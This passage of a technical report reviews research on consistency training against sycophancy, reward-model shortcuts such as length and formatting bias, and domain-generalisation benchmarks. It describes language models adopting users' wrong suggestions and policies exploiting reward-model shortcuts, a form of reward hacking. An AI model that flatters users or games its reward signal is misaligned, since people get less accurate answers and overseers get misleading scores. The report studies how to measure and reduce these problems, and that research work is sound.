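Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had apparently made the models less responsive to cues without removing the mechanism by which cues affect answers.

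A developer could easily miss this dependence on position. Gautam and colleagues found that AttCT nearly eliminated the influence of cues in a held-out test, but according to Gupta and colleagues, the test used new questions and reused cue wordings from training. A held-out test can use new questions, new types of cue or new positions, and good results on one kind of test don't imply good results on the others.

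### Why the objective weakens correct cues

All four methods have their lowest loss when the model ignores the cue. The target is the same whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so training does not teach the model to tell them apart. On the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, the BCT target disagreed with it 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. In those cases, training pushed the model away from the right answer.

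Counterfactual invariance requires a model to ignore users' suggestions even when they are correct. If the developer wants users' guesses never to affect the answer, the models behaved as intended. But many developers probably want a model to use good evidence from users and resist bad evidence, which is a different requirement.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often users are right. Averaged over cue positions, ACT made Llama 18.6 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer after a wrong cue, and 24.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after a correct cue. Llama got about 55% of the questions right without a cue, so training prevents about 0.55 × 18.6 = 10.2 errors per 100 wrong suggestions and loses about 0.45 × 24.7 = 11.1 corrections per 100 correct ones. The two effects balance when users are right 10.2/(10.2 + 11.1), or 48%, of the time. If users are right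 more often than that, training lowers accuracy. This is a rough estimate for suggestions given without reasons, and users who give reasons may be more helpful.

### Attempts to keep the useful cues

An obvious remedy is to let the target depend on whether the cue is right. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of this with BCT. The first, Bayes-BCT, samples the target from the model's answer probabilities without the cue, updated as if the cue were right with probability r. Suppose there are four options, the model gives C a 20% chance, the user suggests C, and r is 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies C's probability by 0.8 and the others by 0.2/3, which after normalisation gives C a 75% chance of being the target. The second, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's right answers as targets, corrects its wrong ones when the cue is right, and drops the remaining examples.

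Gupta and colleagues call training selective if correct cues lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. On Gemma, correct cues lost 1.26 times as much as wrong ones with ordinary BCT, 1.45 times with Bayes-BCT and 1.06 times with gold-gated BCT. Both variants preserved more of the correct cues' influence than ordinary BCT did, but mainly because they weakened the effect of training on all cues. Bayes-BCT was also at a disadvantage because only 20% of the training cues were correct and, with an r of 0.8, it treated the cues as far more reliable than they were.

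Training with cues at several positions reduced the influence of wrong cues at the end of the prompt by 93% on Gemma, compared with 18% for ordinary BCT, and by 55% on Llama, where ordinary BCT had increased it. But on Llama it reduced the influence of cues at the front by 38%, compared with 72% for ordinary BCT. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models.

Another possible weakness is that BCT trains on fixed answers written in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write a new answer to the cued prompt at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores every token. The training signal for token y_t is

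δ_t = log p_θ(y_t | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_0(y_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

If the cue makes the model 60% likely to write a token to which the frozen copy assigns a probability of 15%, δ_t is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. This approach is called on-policy because the current model generates the training text, so the model is trained to recover from its own mistakes.

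Across three models, the original versions adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. On-policy training also preserved other abilities better. After training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks with BCT and at most about 7 with on-policy training. But on-policy training takes more compute, because each step requires new answers from the model and a second pass by the frozen copy.

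Han and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from their results how the model responded to correct ones. The average of δ_t is still lowest when the model ignores the cue, which gives no reason to expect it to ignore only wrong suggestions.

Rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones looks more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning on questions where the suggestion was right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The trained models still performed well when the suggestion was right. Gupta and colleagues also cite Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), who found that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting useful persuasion, and that training on preferences between answers can teach both. These methods need someone to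 supply the correct answers or preferences, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

### Stress tests for reward models

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a score that stands in for human judgement. Reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the usual model assumes that

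P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, this implies a 73% chance that people prefer A. If people chose the longer answer in most of the training pairs, the reward model can use length as a shortcut. The language model then learns to write long answers because they earn high scores. Training against a reward model therefore causes a severe distribution shift towards answers that its shortcuts overrate.

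*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a stress test for this problem built from RewardBench, a standard set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. It applies 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Extra quotation marks may make an answer's style slightly worse, so a lower score could be reasonable. The test therefore measures whether the reward model still ranks the better answer first after an edit to both answers.

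In the benchmark's maths questions, the better answer always gives its result in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could score well by preferring boxes. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. High accuracy on the original questions was therefore weak evidence of mathematical judgement.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, which is consistency training applied to scores. The table compares its ranking accuracy with that of a standard reward model.

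| Kind of question | Standard, original inputs | Standard, edited inputs | Penalised, original inputs | Penalised, edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalised model lost less accuracy than the standard model when inputs were edited, in every category and even on edits it had never trained on. On safety questions, however, its accuracy fell less only because it started lower, and it did worse than the standard model on both original and edited inputs. In the other three categories, it scored 2 to 4 points lower on original inputs and 3 to 4 points higher on edited ones. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training data helped less. When the reward models were used to improve a language model's answers, those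 produced with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons.

### Penalties on named features

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a particular feature can penalise that reliance directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. Length can take many values, so they sort answers into bins, such as short, medium and long, and add up the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins. The training loss is the usual loss on preferences plus λ times this sum. The penalty needs no edited answers, which helps because it is hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without losing content.

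In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, people read an answer and then choose or reject it, so the input causes the label. Features such as length also influence the choice directly, because people are biased. This gives the marginal condition, that scores should be independent of length. The researchers acknowledge that this condition doesn't guarantee invariance.

They also tried a conditional penalty, which compares scores separately among chosen and rejected answers. They justified it on practical grounds, but it doesn't follow from their graph. If people favour long answers, the long answers they rejected were probably worse than the short ones, so even an invariant reward model would incur this penalty.

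Even the marginal penalty would be unsuitable if long answers were more often correct, perhaps because careful writers explain their steps. The penalty would then push a reward model that based its scores only on correctness to score long answers too low.

Wang and colleagues report that the method reduced all four biases they tested: sycophancy, length, associations with particular concepts, and discrimination. Their sycophancy test was partly artificial because they added "Yes, you are right." to the better answer in 80% of pairs and to the worse one in the rest. In real use, flattery may take many forms, and the developer would have to detect them all to compute the penalty.

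Other researchers have tried to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average score barely changed with the length of preferred maths answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) illustrates how much shortcuts can reduce accuracy. In its experiments, which varied the association between a concept and people's preferences, a standard reward model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, compared with 49% for random scores.

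### Crome: specifying quality instead of style

Length and flattery are well known, but a reward model may use shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that requires no list of irrelevant features. It adds two kinds of training pair:

1. A language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or damage one of them, while changing as little else as possible. Training treats the better version as preferred.
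2. The method takes two existing answers and places them under an unrelated question. Neither is now of any use, so training treats them as tied.

For example, a long, neatly formatted explanation of photosynthesis and a short, plain one might both be given as answers to a question about income tax. The differences in length and formatting shouldn't affect their scores. In the worked example, a similar tie would be between two pictures of healthy skin, one with ink and one without.

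If Δ is the difference between two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the loss on a tied pair is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss for pairs that should score equally is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would favour unequal scores. The other pairs use the usual preference loss. Before training, a filter removes the added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

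Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. They tested reward models that compare two answers directly and models that score each answer separately. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, direct comparison | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
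| Gemma 2 9B, separate scores | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct comparison | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separate scores | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, direct comparison | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, separate scores | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points and came mostly from safety and reasoning questions. On safety questions, the lead was 6.5 to 12.4 points. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three.

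A reward model can score higher on RewardBench by judging quality better without being any more invariant, so the reWordBench edits test invariance more directly. The 9B Gemma model with direct comparison beat both alternatives on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit that the researchers reproduced. However, its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original benchmark, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%, so much of its lead on edited inputs came from its higher accuracy on the original benchmark.

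### Does Crome avoid the need for a list?

Crome has no training pairs that specifically target typing errors, quotation marks or misleading code comments, yet it improved accuracy on most such edits, so the claim holds to that extent. But the developer still has to list the core features instead of the irrelevant ones, and any core feature missing from that list gets no targeted training pairs.

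Joshi and He found this problem with label-changing edits, which can teach a model to undervalue core features that the editors did not change. Crome keeps the original preference pairs, so it may be less vulnerable. The language model that writes the list also has biases. If it treats bullet points as part of clarity, its improved answers will contain more of them, and the reward model will learn to reward them.

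The tied pairs are supposed to correct such side effects, but a reward model could satisfy them by learning to recognise irrelevant answers and giving them all the same low score, while still favouring bullet points in relevant ones. The loss on tied pairs does not prevent this. In practice, every type of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried improved on training with quality edits alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, then treating the two as tied.

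Part of the gain might also come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the edits. With edits from the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the reward model scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.8% with Gemini's edits and 82.5% for RRM. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on having a strong model write the edits, though a stronger one seems to help.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and change one quality attribute at a time, and that quality attributes never affect irrelevant features. They acknowledge that this last assumption can fail, since making an answer clearer may also change its length.

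## Choosing a method, tuning it and comparing it with plain training

Crome works only if a language model can edit answers reliably, and every other method also needs something that a developer may lack. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Can an editor change Z and leave everything else alone?
2. Do the training data record Z?
3. Does every combination of label and Z have enough examples?
4. Can the developer retrain the model, or only send it inputs?

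The table covers all 16 combinations of answers. "Either" means that the answer doesn't affect the choice.

| Reliable editor | Z recorded | Enough examples in every group | Access to weights | Feasible method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Yes | Train on copies with Z edited | Edits change Z fully and preserve the label and core features |
| Yes | Either | Either | No | Average the predictions for edited versions of each input | The same, for every input in use |
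| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Balanced sampling, or group DRO if some groups are much harder | The distribution within each group stays the same |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Causal penalty, with reweighting if the label causes the input | The causal graph is right and the few rare examples are typical |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Infer the groups from a first model's errors | Those errors come from the shortcut |
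| No | No | No | Yes | Label-changing edits by people, or IRM with several data sources | Editors change all the core features and leave Z alone, or the link between Z and the label varies across sources |
| No | Either | Either | No | Test existing models or prompts and choose among them | At least one candidate is good enough |

Editing comes first because it can supply the rare combinations. It also did better than reweighting, IRM and group DRO in the clinical-notes experiment. If a group is empty and no editor is available, no method in the fourth row can replace the missing cases, so the developer has to collect some.

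No fixed number of examples per group is enough, but the standard error of a group's accuracy is a useful guide. At a true accuracy of 80%, it falls from 5.7 percentage points with 50 examples to 2 points with 400. Recording Z for even part of the data lets you use more methods. Of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, only counterfactual knowledge distillation works without group labels.

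### Choosing settings without restoring the shortcut

Most of these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the time to stop training, and group DRO has little effect on a large network without the right regularisation. Developers usually train several models and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that this choice is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. The choice needs its own assumption about how the new data will relate to the training data. The paper calls an algorithm incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

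Suppose a developer in the worked example tries three penalty strengths. With no penalty, training produces the ink predictor. With a moderate penalty, it produces the border predictor, and with an excessive one, it produces a model that calls every lesion benign. Which model the developer chooses depends on the validation criterion.

| Criterion | Model selected | Information about the shift |
|---|---|---|
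| Average accuracy on held-out training data | Ink predictor | None, because it assumes there is no shift |
| Average accuracy on hospitals left out of training | Ink predictor, if ink is a similarly good guide everywhere | How much existing hospitals differ from one another |
| Worst-group accuracy | Border predictor | Which attribute's link with the label may change |
| Flip rate alone | Border predictor or constant predictor | Which attribute may change |
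| Highest average accuracy among models with a low flip rate | Border predictor | Which attribute may change |
| Accuracy on labelled cases from the new clinic | Border predictor | The new distribution itself |

Choosing the model with the highest average accuracy means choosing the one with no penalty, which makes the method pointless. Leaving out whole hospitals helps only if the hospitals differ enough. If ink agrees with the diagnosis 95%, 90% and 85% of the time at three hospitals, plain training on any two of them produces a model that relies on ink. These models average 90% accuracy on the hospital left out, so a model that relies on ink still gets chosen.

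Worst-group accuracy favours the right model, but it is noisy. A random fifth of the 1,000 pictures contains about ten from each rare group. Even if the border predictor is truly 80% accurate in every group, its measured worst-group accuracy will be 70% or lower more than half the time. The developer can move more rare cases into the validation set, but this leaves fewer for training. Delzer and Bender point out that published comparisons often use validation data with plenty of rare cases, and so overestimate how well the methods would work in practice.

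A flip rate is less noisy because the developer can measure it on thousands of unlabelled pictures. To rule out the constant predictor, the developer should set a maximum flip rate and choose the most accurate model below it. This rule protects only against reliance on the attribute that the test edits.

The most direct way to choose settings is to test them on labelled cases from the new clinic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this valid for benchmarks. They report such results separately and allow each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the new domain, because unlimited access would amount to training on it. A developer who will use the model only at that clinic can use the labels freely, but needs fresh cases for the final estimate of accuracy.

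Unlabelled cases are a poor substitute for labelled ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without using labels. The algorithms failed on datasets where a strong spurious correlation defined the groups, but not on another dataset that was split by category and had no such correlation.

### Plain training as the baseline

Plain training has settings too, so a comparison means little if researchers tune only the new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each with several domains. The PACS dataset, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. DomainBed trains each model on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the remaining one.

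The first version compared nine algorithms, including plain training. On each dataset, all nine used the same network design and data augmentation, and each got 20 random choices of settings. Repeating the whole study three times meant training 45,900 networks. Plain training averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier results.

Part of the lead on PACS probably came from using a larger network than most earlier work. The comparison under equal conditions is more informative. Its final version covered 14 algorithms, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none beat plain training by more than one point.

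That result is several years old, but it changed how researchers evaluate these methods, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from a benchmark in which no alternative objective significantly beat plain training overall. The largest average gain, 0.8 points, came from ERM++, a refined form of plain training.

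Better pretrained models have made PACS too easy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on features from pretrained models. Plain training scored 87.6% with a small DINOv2 model and 98.6% with a large CLIP model. Telling the classifier which domain each image came from added 1.4 points with DINOv2 and nothing with CLIP. A large model's pretraining data may already include many cartoons and sketches, in which case the test domain isn't new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual supervised pretraining with self-supervised pretraining or none at all, and testing on several domains.

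Vuong and colleagues offer one explanation for the lack of gains. A model can generalise only if its internal representation keeps all the information that the input contains about the core features, and methods that make representations similar across domains can discard some of it. Ensembles combine several models or average one model's weights from different points in training. They preserve more of this information, and Vuong and colleagues report that ensembles beat plain training by a large margin.

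DomainBed also gave the algorithms less information than this report's methods assume. They received each image's domain label, but not the value of an irrelevant attribute. Group DRO treated each domain as a group, so it had no group like "benign moles with ink". The MMD penalty made features similar across domains without using a causal graph. The results are strong evidence against expecting a general-purpose method to help, but weaker evidence about methods that use a known Z.

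### Do causal features transfer better?

Causal theory gives another reason to expect gains. If the causes of an outcome affect it in the same way everywhere, a model that uses only those causes should keep working in a new setting. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset had natural domains, such as racial groups for diabetes.

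The researchers used published research and medical advice to sort the features by causal role. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were clearly causes, including education and past smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some, such as obesity, that may be both causes and effects of diabetes. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects. The researchers trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tried 50 configurations of each, and selected models by validation accuracy in the original domains.

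In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also tended to fall less in new domains, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller than for models restricted to causal features. The causal models had a clearly smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. Adding probable effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where such effects were available. IRM and four other causal methods could run on eight tasks, and they did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of them.

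One reason is that the causal feature sets contained little information. For hospital mortality, only 5 of 7,491 features were clearly causal. In seven of the tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. They think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods succeed. They also suggest why using all the features might work. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, and not in how likely each label is for that kind, the best predictor in one domain is the best in every other. The worked example breaks this condition, because the chance that an inked lesion is a melanoma falls from 90% at the first clinic to 10% at the second.

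### How large must the shift be?

Even when an invariance holds, a model that ignores it may do better under a small shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of two causes and noise, and each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus more noise. Every noise term has a variance of 1. In the new setting, both causes and one symptom receive a shift of size t, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the outcome.

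| Features used | Expected squared error in the new setting |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with all four features is the best of the three up to a t of about 1.2, and it beats the causes-only model up to about 2.4. Beyond that, its error grows without limit. Nastl and Hardt's results are what one would expect if most shifts in their datasets were small in this sense.

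A developer rarely knows t in advance, but a few labelled cases from the new setting can help them choose between models. Let Δ be the difference between two models' expected errors in that setting. For linear regression with ample training data, Kostin and colleagues prove that a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ is enough to do about as well as the better model, if that model's error is close to the lowest possible and the number of cases exceeds a minimum that depends on the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably do this with far fewer than 1/Δ cases.

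The obvious approach, picking the model with the lowest error on the new cases, may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². Their procedure is more economical:

1. Train a model on half of the new cases, and discard any candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's.
2. Use the other half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor.
3. Discard candidates that are too far from the combined predictor, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

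In the skin-cancer example, comparing all four features with the best invariant set gives a Δ of 0.83 when t is 3, so 1/Δ is about 1. When t is 1.3, Δ is only 0.02 and 1/Δ is about 47. Small differences are therefore hard to detect, although the actual number of cases needed depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify. When the difference is small, however, choosing the wrong model does little harm. Knowing the invariance is most valuable under large shifts, where a few labelled cases can also confirm that the invariant model is better. A developer with no such cases has to rely on the worst-case guarantee.

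### Do these tests examine the right thing?

Selecting causal features is different from encoding one known invariance. In the worked example, the disease causes the irregular border, so Nastl and Hardt's rule would remove the border as well as the ink and leave a model that does no better than guessing. Enforcing invariance to ink would let the model keep using the border.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) also questions how Nastl and Hardt classified the features. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many features classed as causal had some of the least stable relations to the outcome, while the relations of many others barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or unobserved causes interfered, and in both cases a model with all the features would benefit from the stable ones.

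They also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r contains the others. The value of s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test. If r is a single feature independent of x, b is 1, and both r and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, a model with all the features has an expected squared error of 1 when s stays the same and 5 when it reverses. A model with only x has an error of 2 in both cases. This shows that relying on an unstable feature is risky, but the result would be the same if r were a cause of y.

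Many benchmarks never include such a reversal. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new inputs are of a kind the training data didn't cover, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation changes or reverses. Invariance to Z mainly defends against correlation shift. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that one common benchmark tests models on images taken several years after the training images, without reversing any correlation from training. According to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), the features specific to a domain don't correlate with the classes in standard domain-generalisation benchmarks. A model can therefore do worse on an unfamiliar style without having used a shortcut.

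Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to detect unsuitable benchmarks. They compare many models' accuracy on ordinary held-out data with their accuracy on the shifted data. If the two rise together across models, a pattern called accuracy on the line, the benchmark is unlikely to penalise shortcuts.

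In the worked example, the ink predictor beats the border predictor on ordinary held-out data. It still wins, by 85% to 80%, at a clinic where ink agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time, so a benchmark built there would favour the shortcut. At the clinic with 10% agreement, the border predictor wins. Salaudeen and colleagues found the first pattern, where the shortcut still wins, in most leading benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), their analysis included datasets from DomainBed.

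An overall average can also hide subsets of a shifted test set where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, and some of those they found contained more than half of the test set. Such a search may find some subsets by chance, but they report that the examples in the subsets shared meaningful features.

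Even a complete reversal of a spurious correlation doesn't ensure a large gain over plain training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Other methods significantly beat plain training only when the correlation was extreme and then flipped, which pushed plain training below chance. Even then, these methods did much worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

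### What to demand from a claim of invariance

Anyone who claims that a model is invariant should report:

1. The attribute, the values and kinds of edit tested, and the largest change in output that counts as a pass.
2. The flip rate and the number of independent test cases, along with a sensitivity test in which a core feature changes.
3. How often Z agrees with the label in the training data and in the test data. If the two rates are similar, high test accuracy says little about invariance.
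4. The accuracy and number of examples in each group, as well as the average.
5. A plain-training baseline with the same network, pretraining and effort spent on tuning. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) sets a good example by running its own baseline instead of copying published figures. Such details matter: in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), changing only the optimiser could change accuracy for subgroups, and the better optimiser depended on the dataset.
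6. The rule for choosing settings and the final version of the model, and whether data from the test setting influenced either choice.
7. Results from several training runs and more than one kind of shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on different shifted test sets, after allowing for ordinary accuracy. Doing well on one set sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, depending on the model and the pair of sets.
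8. The cost on ordinary data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two vision-language models on a wider range of spurious correlations raised their accuracy on new cases of this kind but lowered it on ordinary images.
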